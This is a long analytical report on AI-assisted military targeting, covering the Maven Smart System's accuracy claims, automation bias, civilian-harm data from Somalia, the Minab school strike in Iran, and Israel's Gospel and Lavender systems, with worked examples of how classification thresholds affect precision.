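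These figures seem to describe the share of tanks that the software recognised. They do not give its precision, which is the share of objects it marked as tanks that were tanks. A model that finds 60 of 100 tanks might also mark five tractors as tanks, or 500, and the published figures would be the same. Those false identifications matter more to civilians on the ground than missed tanks do.

A recognition rate of 60% can still be useful when there are too few analysts. If 100 tanks were spread evenly over a large set of images and analysts had time to view only a tenth of the images, they would find about eight tanks at a recognition rate of 84%. Software that scanned every image at 60% would find about 60, and the analysts could then check its suggestions. This approach depends on analysts doing those checks, and they would have no reason to look for the 40 or so tanks the software missed.

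The software has very likely improved since 2024, but no newer accuracy figures appear to be public. CSIS says that by all accounts its performance has improved dramatically, but gives no number. In *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a US military news piece from DVIDS, a sergeant major in the Army's V Corps credits systems like Maven with faster and better decisions, though this is a user's opinion. The military probably has better data, since it hired a company called MORSE to test and evaluate the software continuously during the development of MSS. Alongside this testing, developers updated the software and soldiers tried it in exercises on a 90-day cycle.

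This cycle produced some of the best evidence that users can keep their trust in line with the software's performance. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. At other times, operators switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. However, these are anecdotes from interviews with a unit that had helped build the system and had its engineers on hand. Not all of the 20,000 people using MSS by 2025 could count on that kind of help. Users can also react only to a decline they notice, and there is little to alert them when a model starts missing more vehicles.

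### "Accept, accept, accept"

CSIS says MSS can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It infers this from the design, which lets users assign tasks in the interface and check the AI's labels, but it offers no data on whether users actually check them.

By contrast, Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and came to trust the system. As possible targets appeared on his screen, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged them. His change of mind looks like automation bias.

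One man's experience cannot show how common this is. GZERO Media's summary gives no error rate for the suggestions, so his trust may have been justified. It is also unclear what his click did. A quick decision was less serious if the click confirmed a label that a second person would later examine than if it sent the target on towards a strike. The two accounts are compatible, since a system can make checking easy and still gradually reduce people's reasons to check.

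The military could answer much of this with data it may already have. MSS could record how long each reviewer looks at a target, whether they open the underlying images and how often they reject one. Testers could insert targets they know are wrong and count how many get through. If reviewers accepted those as readily as the rest, human review would be preventing very few mistakes. Nothing public suggests that the Pentagon has run such a test on MSS. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington about this concern.

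### A car in Syria and the air campaign in Somalia

A correct detection can still end badly, as it did in an early case in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Manson's book to describe Maven's part in the raid. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

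A man named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he had been in the vehicle, going home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misidentified it. The software also found something nobody else had seen, which left the commander with a decision to make during a raid, when he had little time to find out more.

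The same article contains the only published attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, and the news site The Intercept jointly published the article in November 2026. According to Manson, Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a base in Somalia that US special forces used. Shabibi therefore compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after it. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

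| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since at the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 reflect a higher average toll per strike, but with numbers this small, one or two very deadly strikes could account for much of that difference.

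The timing makes it very hard to attribute either part to Maven. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed an earlier requirement of near certainty before a strike. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that the government let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. Shabibi himself names these changes, along with greater use of private contractors. Looser rules alone would be expected to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, which is the pattern in the table.

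The new rules also make the baseline less reliable, because they were already in force for roughly the last nine months of the "before" period. A better comparison would set those nine months, with looser rules but no Maven, against the months after December 2017. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules, would be better still. Only the Pentagon could do that, but it rarely discloses which strikes involved AI and may not always know. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the department, when asked about civilian deaths from strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had played a role.

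The casualty counts are disputed. For the whole campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from strikes with reasonably good reporting, while the US military has confirmed five. Shabibi's counts for his two periods alone total at least 104, so he probably included some reports with weaker documentation. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* argues that Airwars sometimes attributes other countries' strikes to the United States. That criticism concerns 2023, and it would affect Shabibi's comparison only if the errors were more common in one of his two periods.

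Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim, but he does not conclude that it killed more civilians. His data support this conclusion, though they would look much the same if Maven had slightly reduced the harm from a more aggressive campaign. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but its published reply contains no figures. The argument that Maven contributed to the increase in strikes is somewhat stronger, because the project's purpose was to find more targets faster, but the looser rules alone could explain the increase.

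### Permanent funding and NATO's purchase

The Pentagon has committed to MSS without waiting for better evidence. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that the system would become a programme of record, which gives it its own place in the defence budget and signals long-term support. He also moved its oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which had shared responsibility for it with the NGA since 2022. Feinberg justified the decision by citing the system's importance to CJADC2, the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

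By then MSS was already hard to do without. Every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. CSIS estimates that MSS has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from about 20,000 in May 2025 using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

NATO bought its own version of MSS in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. A NATO official quoted in *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, called MSS "the Microsoft Windows of warfighting". Some NATO members had tried the American system in a 2023 Scarlet Dragon exercise, where limits on each user's access let them share a map without seeing everything the Americans could. MSS also includes an LLM tool that helps staff work out which intelligence they may release to partners.

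A common system makes it much easier for allies to share information, but it could also make their agreement less useful as a check. If an American analyst accepts a wrong detection and it appears on the alliance's map, a Dutch or Polish officer looking at the map will see a target that an ally has already confirmed. Unless that officer can consult a different sensor or a source of their own, their approval adds little evidence that the detection is correct.

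## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had used the Maven Smart System to prepare its targets. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the public account comes largely from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

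### The attack and the number of dead

The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. US and Israeli attacks across the country began at 9.45am local time, according to US officials cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The news agency AP (2026) reconstructed the next hour from video, satellite images and interviews. When the teachers heard that Tehran was being bombed, they phoned parents and asked them to collect their children early. At 10.15, state media announced that all schools would close. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45, and some children were still waiting to be picked up shortly before the explosions.

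AP found damage to at least five buildings in the compound but could not establish how many munitions hit the school. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles had struck the building and its grounds. Bloomberg's investigation, the fullest account so far, also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). President Trump at first suggested Iran was responsible. But weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

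The death toll is uncertain because Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet, and nobody has published a complete list of names. A Minab resident told AP that doctors had estimated at least 108 bodies by the end of the day. Iranian state media reported about 150 dead the next day and 168 soon afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites at least 175 dead, a figure Iranian authorities gave to the New York Times. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives the highest toll, 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people, and attributes it to state media. Since AP gives 168 as the total, The New Arab may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

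In March, an Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) doubted all of these figures because only sources linked to the Iranian government had confirmed them. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, later identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab*. This is probably the best count available because it is based on identified people, but it would leave out any victim not yet identified. The United States has not confirmed a figure.

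The school had links to the Guard. AP reports that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name, set up for families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the neighbouring base, while others came from local families, many from the Baluch minority. These links did not make the building a military target. Human Rights Watch said in March that nobody had offered evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds at the time.

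### The checks a planned target should pass

The US military calls the path from intelligence to attack the "kill chain". According to the Los Angeles Times, it has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. When staff plan a strike in advance, as they did at Minab, these people have several chances to find a mistake before launch. The table lists the main checks and what officials have disclosed about each.

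| Check | What staff should establish | What officials have disclosed about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | What the site is, how the enemy uses it and exactly where it is | Central Command worked from old data that listed a Guard facility |
| Vetting | Whether the intelligence about the site is accurate | It is unclear whether this check took place |
| Validation | Whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and orders | The Guard's navy was a priority, so a site listed as a Guard facility fitted the plan |
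| No-strike list | Whether the site is a protected place, such as a school or hospital | Nothing |
| Collateral damage estimation | How much harm the chosen weapon would probably do to civilians | Nothing |
| Legal advice | Whether the attack would be lawful on the known facts | Nothing about the advice given |
| Approval | Whether a commander with the authority to do so accepts the target | Nothing about who approved it or what that person saw |

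Vetting is the check most likely to catch an outdated record, but it is optional under US doctrine, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign.

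The later checks depend heavily on the first. If the records do not list a building as a school, it will probably be missing from the no-strike list too. Staff who believe the building houses a naval unit will assume the people inside are military and look for civilians in the surrounding streets instead. A lawyer who receives the same file will probably see a lawful target. The New Indian Express (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's investigation, reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage.

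A civilian harm mitigation team might have provided a source other than this file. Such teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and propose less dangerous ways to attack. This review was not mandatory, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had become routine in recent years. Nobody from Central Command's team reviewed the Minab site, partly because cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced the team from ten people to one and partly because of a decision not to involve it in planning. It is unclear whether the team would have found the school, but it would have had to ask who used the area. The other reviewers could avoid that question by trusting the file.

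### How an old record stayed in use

Satellite images from 2013 showed the school building and the base as parts of one compound. According to The New Arab, a fence and a separate school entrance had appeared by 2016. The Los Angeles Times reports that the walls and entrances separating the two sites seem to have been complete by 2017. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also operated openly, so identifying it as a school did not require secret intelligence.

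In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no connection to the main targeting database. It is unclear how much the analyst wrote. The Los Angeles Times mentions remarks about modifications to the site, while the headline of The Decoder's article describes a note saying that it was a school. According to Outlook India, a US official told AP that internal military records had identified the building as a school years earlier, which may refer to the same note or to a different record. The difference matters because a record of a school was a reason to take the site off the list, while a remark about new walls was a reason to look again.

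The main database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB, is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry.

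The targeting staff also worked from satellite imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, since an image from 2019 should have shown walls that were complete by 2017 and a football pitch that was visible in 2018. The image may have been older than reported, or not sharp enough to show these details. It may also have shown them without anyone recognising a school, which would be a more serious human failure because the reviewers would have had the evidence.

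In July, CNN cited three sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated information, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". According to The New Arab's summary of the report, the sources said that ignoring the alerts contributed directly to the strike. Analysts had been unable to update all the information before the war began.

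Failing to act on these warnings is harder to excuse than missing the 2019 note, because the warnings appeared in the system that staff were using to develop targets. However, the summary does not give the number of targets that had a warning. If nearly every target had one, the warnings would have been little help in deciding which files to check first. It would also mean that commanders went ahead with a list despite being told that much of the intelligence behind it was old.

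### What staff expected Maven to do

Staff used Maven after the original intelligence work and before the later stages of review. They entered the Minab site with the wrong classification, alongside other possible targets, and it ended up among the recommended targets for the first day. The Los Angeles Times does not make clear whether the software ranked the site highly or staff chose it while using the software.

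*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that the school was on an AI-generated target list, but that it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials who described the Minab inquiry have not publicly connected Claude to the school. The site had been in US records for years, so finding it did not require Claude or Maven's computer vision.

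The most important evidence about automation bias comes from the officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg. According to the Los Angeles Times, they said some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some had expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about possible targets, but it is not clear why.

Palantir replied that it was responsible neither for the data fed into Maven nor for finding flaws in the intelligence. The company also said that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

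Nobody has published evidence that Maven malfunctioned. The software seems to have passed on a wrong entry from a government database, which is what it would do if it worked as designed. This supports Palantir's defence, but it does not explain why users thought the system was checking their intelligence. A platform that combines many data sources in one picture can easily give the impression that it has also checked them against each other. If it has not, users need to be told, preferably on the screen where they approve a target.

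The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg are also hard to reconcile. CNN reported that officials ignored the software's warnings, while Bloomberg reported that staff assumed the software would warn them about a problem, which it apparently did not. Both could be true if the alerts were based only on a record's age, while staff expected Maven to compare the record with newer evidence. Different people may also have been using different systems. The difference affects the remedy, because better warnings would help staff who were waiting for one but would do little for officials who were already ignoring them.

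### Bad data, haste and automation bias

Klare reports that US officials first attributed the strike to "human error in wartime", telling the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were listing heavy reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence, compressed planning and the missing civilian-harm review. One way to weigh each cause is to ask whether the strike would still have happened without it.

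Without the bad data, the strike on the school almost certainly would not have happened. There is no sign that American planners knew they were attacking a school, and a correct database entry would have given them strong reason to remove it from the target list. Bad target data also predates Maven. The Decoder reports that US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Staff working from printouts of the same database could have made the same mistake.

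The bad entry explains only how the error began, however, since armed forces check targets to catch such mistakes. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, the military had lost some of the skill needed to check the software's output before it began using the software.

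Haste is a plausible reason why nobody caught the mistake. The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and that staff then had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days. According to the Los Angeles Times, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists, including checking how targets fitted the operation's objectives, from hours to several minutes. This does not mean that reviewers spent several minutes on each target or had only several minutes for the whole list.

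As a hypothetical example of the workload, suppose that 20 reviewers work for 12 hours on 1,000 targets. That is 240 person-hours, or 14.4 person-minutes per target. If three people have to look at each target separately, each has less than five minutes for it.

Even 14 minutes would be enough to open a recent commercial satellite image, and at Minab such an image would have shown the dividing walls. A shortage of time might therefore not explain the failure by itself, unless reviewers needed all of it for other questions. To look at the image, they would also have needed a reason to doubt the file, or a rule requiring them to check a recent image of every target.

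The same reviewers could also spend more time on files that carry a warning about old intelligence. If 100 of the 1,000 files had one, the reviewers could spend two minutes on each of the other 900 and still have just over two hours for each flagged file. This is the strongest argument for taking such warnings seriously under time pressure. The approach works only if the warnings are selective and nobody can simply dismiss them.

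The real review time is unknown because the Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed the targets, how long they worked or how they divided the list. US lists of fixed targets in Iran go back decades, so some of the checking may have happened years earlier. For Minab, that earlier work may have made matters worse, because a target that has been on file for years can look well established even if nobody has checked it recently.

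The time pressure was also partly a choice. Laurie Blank, who worked in the office of the Pentagon's general counsel under the Biden administration, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack. NDTV quotes her as saying that this applies especially when a country launches an operation by choice. A school building cannot move, so Central Command could have left any doubtful site for a later day. Delay did carry risk, because the first-day plan was meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That is a reason to strike missile launchers and command posts quickly, but a much weaker reason to strike a site whose record nobody had recently verified.

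Automation bias is harder to establish than the other two causes. It contributed only if the people who handled the Minab file trusted Maven too much and so skipped a check they could have made. The officials' account suggests that "some" personnel trusted Maven too much, but it does not show that these people reviewed the school. Even without Maven, they might have missed the error, as earlier reviews of the building had.

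If both conditions held, the reviewers made an error of omission. They would have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound, when the software was not checking for that. Unlike the Patriot crew that accepted a wrong label on a radar track, they would have had no wrong recommendation from an image classifier to accept.

The evidence comes from people with a stake in what gets blamed. An official can shift some blame from the command by pointing to the software, and Palantir can protect its product by pointing to the data. With that caution, the most likely explanation is a combination of three causes. The outdated record started the error, and haste probably made it less likely that anyone would find it. Misplaced trust in Maven may have reduced that chance further, but its effect is the least certain of the three.

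### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Central Command has added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

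Refreshing planned targets is the most direct of these changes because it addresses the age of the information. A recent image of the Minab school would have been useful whether or not any AI examined it. Public accounts do not give a maximum age for imagery or specify whether a strike can proceed if nobody has completed the new procedure.

The added AI checks could catch errors that people miss, particularly where the evidence is spread across many sources. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. This would cost little and give staff a source independent of the military database. It would also introduce errors, since public maps can be out of date and someone could label a military building as a school. Doubtful sites would therefore have to go to a person with enough time to resolve them.

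A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but their performance is hard to judge because nobody has published how many errors they found, how many they missed or how many false alarms they raised. A useful test would be to run the functions on past records of sites known to have changed from military to civilian use, and count how many they flag.

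Some users wrongly believed that Maven would point out old or inconsistent intelligence, and this seems to have misled staff before the strike. The changes could also strengthen that belief. Now that Maven does point out such problems in some cases, users have more reason to assume that the intelligence on a target without a flag is sound. They could reasonably rely on that assumption only if they knew how often Maven misses a problem, which Central Command would first need to measure.

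More alerts would not solve the problem CNN described. If officials can ignore a warning to save time, they may also ignore a more accurate one. The Pentagon could require a named person to resolve each alert and record the evidence before a target moves to the next stage. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether it already does this.

The database remains a weak point. The Yeshiva World reports that, according to Pentagon officials, Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and cannot correct entries in the authoritative intelligence databases. Keeping software from rewriting intelligence records is sensible, because a false correction could spread to every system that uses them. But it means an analyst who sees a new flag must also get the original entry changed. Otherwise, another unit may start again from the same wrong record.

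### The UN finding and the unpublished investigation

In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that harmed civilians. According to the Hindustan Times, the finding covered the Minab strike and a strike in Lamerd the same day that killed 22 people. The mission said the United States had failed to meet its obligation under the law of war to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

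The mission's 18-page report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require to convict. A prosecution would have to prove who knew what. Human Rights Watch explains that a serious violation is a war crime when individuals commit it deliberately or recklessly. The reported warnings could therefore matter a great deal, because an officer who dismissed repeated warnings might be found reckless more readily than one who received a wrong file and no warnings.

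The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. That reply does not address the mission's main criticism, the failure to verify the target.

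The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but in March the New York Times reported that a preliminary US inquiry had found American forces responsible. CNN later reported that the first two phases of the battle damage assessment had confirmed this within a week of the strike. The Pentagon never authorised the third phase, which was meant to identify the causes and in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally examine all the available information, according to *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary of the CNN report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* also relays CNN's report of a delay.

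A separate command investigation began in March under a general from outside Central Command. Fox News reported that Hegseth promised to share the truth "when we have it". Central Command's Admiral Brad Cooper later told Congress that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In July, Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

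On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI, including Maven, had played in selecting the school. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued, according to NDTV. In October, people familiar with the matter said Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

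A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and a draft Senate bill also seeks its release. The House deadline would not start while the Pentagon still described the investigation as unfinished, and giving the report to a committee would not necessarily make it public. The Pentagon appears not to have published the report by early December 2026. Around that time, Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* described investigations into civilian deaths in Iran as deliberately delayed.

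## Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The school in Minab was already in American records when planners used Maven to prepare their targets. In Gaza, the Israeli military used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to find new targets. Gospel proposes buildings and other sites to attack. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December. The Israeli military has described its software only in general terms, so most details come from intelligence personnel who spoke to reporters anonymously. Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

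### Two kinds of target

In December 2024, The Washington Post described Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, as a system that sits on top of hundreds of predictive algorithms. Analysts use it to search "the pool", a store of military intelligence that includes intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, a list of precise locations to strike.

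Some of these sites are much more clearly military than others. Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on press reports, lists tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected fighters, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that Israel attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. An analyst may be able to confirm a buried rocket launcher from a good image, but can learn little from one about who lives in a house. Sensor data cannot confirm that a building is a power target, because that label reflects a decision about what to attack.

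Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that the AI-supported targeting directorate produced 100 a day during an 11-day war in 2021. The military attacked half of those, he added in a longer quotation in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*. That would be about 550 attacks, fairly close to the 450 that a commander in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, credited to data science in the same war. Neither man said how many of the targets were correct.

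Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100, according to Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. A separate tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks people's phones and alerts an officer when a marked person enters a family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel uses a tool with this function but could not confirm how it works.

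The two systems overlap. According to the Post, estimates from the various algorithms fed into Gospel, and Gospel's targets include the homes of suspected fighters. A strike on a suspected fighter at home may therefore depend on a score for the person, a location for their phone and an estimate of how many other people are in the house, any of which can be wrong.

### From a score to a list

The software scores people by comparing facts about them, called features. Lavender's reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appearing in Hamas files, and often changing phone number or address. In a war, frequent changes of phone or address can become weaker evidence that someone is a militant. Bombing and evacuation orders force civilians to move, and one of Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza changed phones all the time. If nobody adjusted the system for this, civilians'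 scores could have risen because they had fled.

The software also needs labelled examples. Human Rights Watch infers from a 2023 talk by Unit 8200's head of AI that the system uses "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, engineers label known members of armed groups and leave everyone else unlabelled, so the unlabelled group includes both civilians and unidentified fighters. The software looks for characteristics that distinguish the known members, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Without a set of confirmed civilians, engineers cannot directly measure how often the system wrongly flags civilians.

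The labels may have been too broad. A source who worked with the data science team told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He did not consider them militants. Software trained on these examples will look for people who communicate like civil defence workers. It could perform well in a test that used the same labels and still flag people who had no part in the fighting.

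Someone must choose a threshold before a score marks anyone as a target. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the Unit 8200 speaker said in his talk. Human Rights Watch, again relying on press reports, says officers set the threshold. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when they ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold because superiors were shouting for more. At times they also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software began to return police officers and civil defence staff.

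Setting the threshold is therefore a command decision about how much risk of killing the wrong person to accept for each additional fighter. An engineer can estimate how a lower threshold will change the error rate but has no technical basis for saying what rate is acceptable. It is unclear whose approval a change required. One source said that when attacks slowed, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, and that senior officers did not make such decisions.

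### What six officers told +972

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. The Guardian's parallel story, *The Machine Did It Coldly*, drew on the same six interviews, so it does not independently confirm the officers' accounts. The four most quoted figures also come from different numbers of people.

| Claim | Figure | Who made it |
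|---|---|---|
| People flagged by Lavender | About 37,000 | Four of the officers |
| Correct results in a hand-checked sample of several hundred | 90% | Officers describing an internal check; their number is not given |
| Time spent reviewing each person | About 20 seconds | One senior officer, B., describing his own work |
| Civilians whom a strike on one junior fighter could kill | Up to 15 or up to 20 | Two officers, who gave different limits |

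B. said that the number peaked at 37,000 and kept changing with the threshold. That figure is the number of potential targets, not the number of people Israel attacked.

The officers said that Lavender was only an aid at first. About two weeks into the war, after the sample was checked, the army let them adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. They were to treat the result almost as an order. B. spent his 20 seconds checking that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. He said he did this dozens of times a day and "had zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

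This check could not catch what B. called the most common mistake, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The score might be accurate for the phone's former owner, but the new user's voice would also be male. A reviewer would have needed to find out who was using the phone that day.

The officers disagreed about how long the strikes on junior fighters lasted. One, E., said that the army bombed these men en masse only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, these strikes were nearly over by the time the army approved the automatic use of the lists. Under the other account, unchecked Lavender results could have led to strikes for much longer. Without dated strike records, nobody outside the military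 can tell which account is closer to the truth.

### What "90% accurate" can mean

As with Maven's figures for tanks, the claim that Lavender was 90% accurate could mean that the software flags 90% of fighters, or that 90% of the people it flags are fighters. The difference is large when fighters are a small share of the population.

Suppose a population of 1,000,000 includes 30,000 fighters, and a classifier correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 27,000 fighters and 48,500 of the other 970,000 people, so only about 36% of the 75,500 people on the list are fighters. Most of the list is wrong, even though the error rate for civilians is only 5%, because civilians far outnumber fighters.

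For 90% of the flagged people to be fighters, the list could include only 3,000 wrong names alongside the same 27,000 correct ones, so the classifier would have to flag about 0.3% of civilians instead of 5%. The officers' claim about Lavender concerns precision, the share of flagged people who were correctly identified, since the army reportedly checked how many of the people the system had selected were affiliated with Hamas. The 36% in the example is therefore not an estimate of Lavender's performance.

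Precision depends on the threshold, however. The table below applies three thresholds to the same imaginary population. The rates for the lowest threshold come from the example above, and the others are invented.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Total | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 (50%) | 970 (0.1%) | 15,970 | 94% |
| Middle | 22,500 (75%) | 4,850 (0.5%) | 27,350 | 82% |
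| Low | 27,000 (90%) | 48,500 (5%) | 75,500 | 36% |

The people added each time the threshold is lowered are less likely to be fighters than the people on the list as a whole. Going from the middle threshold to the low one adds 4,500 fighters and 43,650 others, so only about 9% of the new names are correct. A commander who lowers the threshold because the day's targets have run out is choosing from this group. An officer who remembers that the system scored well in a test may not know that its results have changed.

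Checking the target's sex would catch only some of the errors. If half of the 48,500 wrongly flagged people were women and reviewers removed all of them, 24,250 wrongly flagged men would remain, and fighters would still make up only 53% of the list.

The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, infers from a 10% error rate that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700, but applying the sample's error rate to the full list assumes that both used the same threshold. The army reportedly tested the sample two weeks into the war, but the list's length changed with the threshold, and 37,000 was its peak. If the threshold was lower at the peak than when the army tested the sample, more than 10% of the list was probably wrong.

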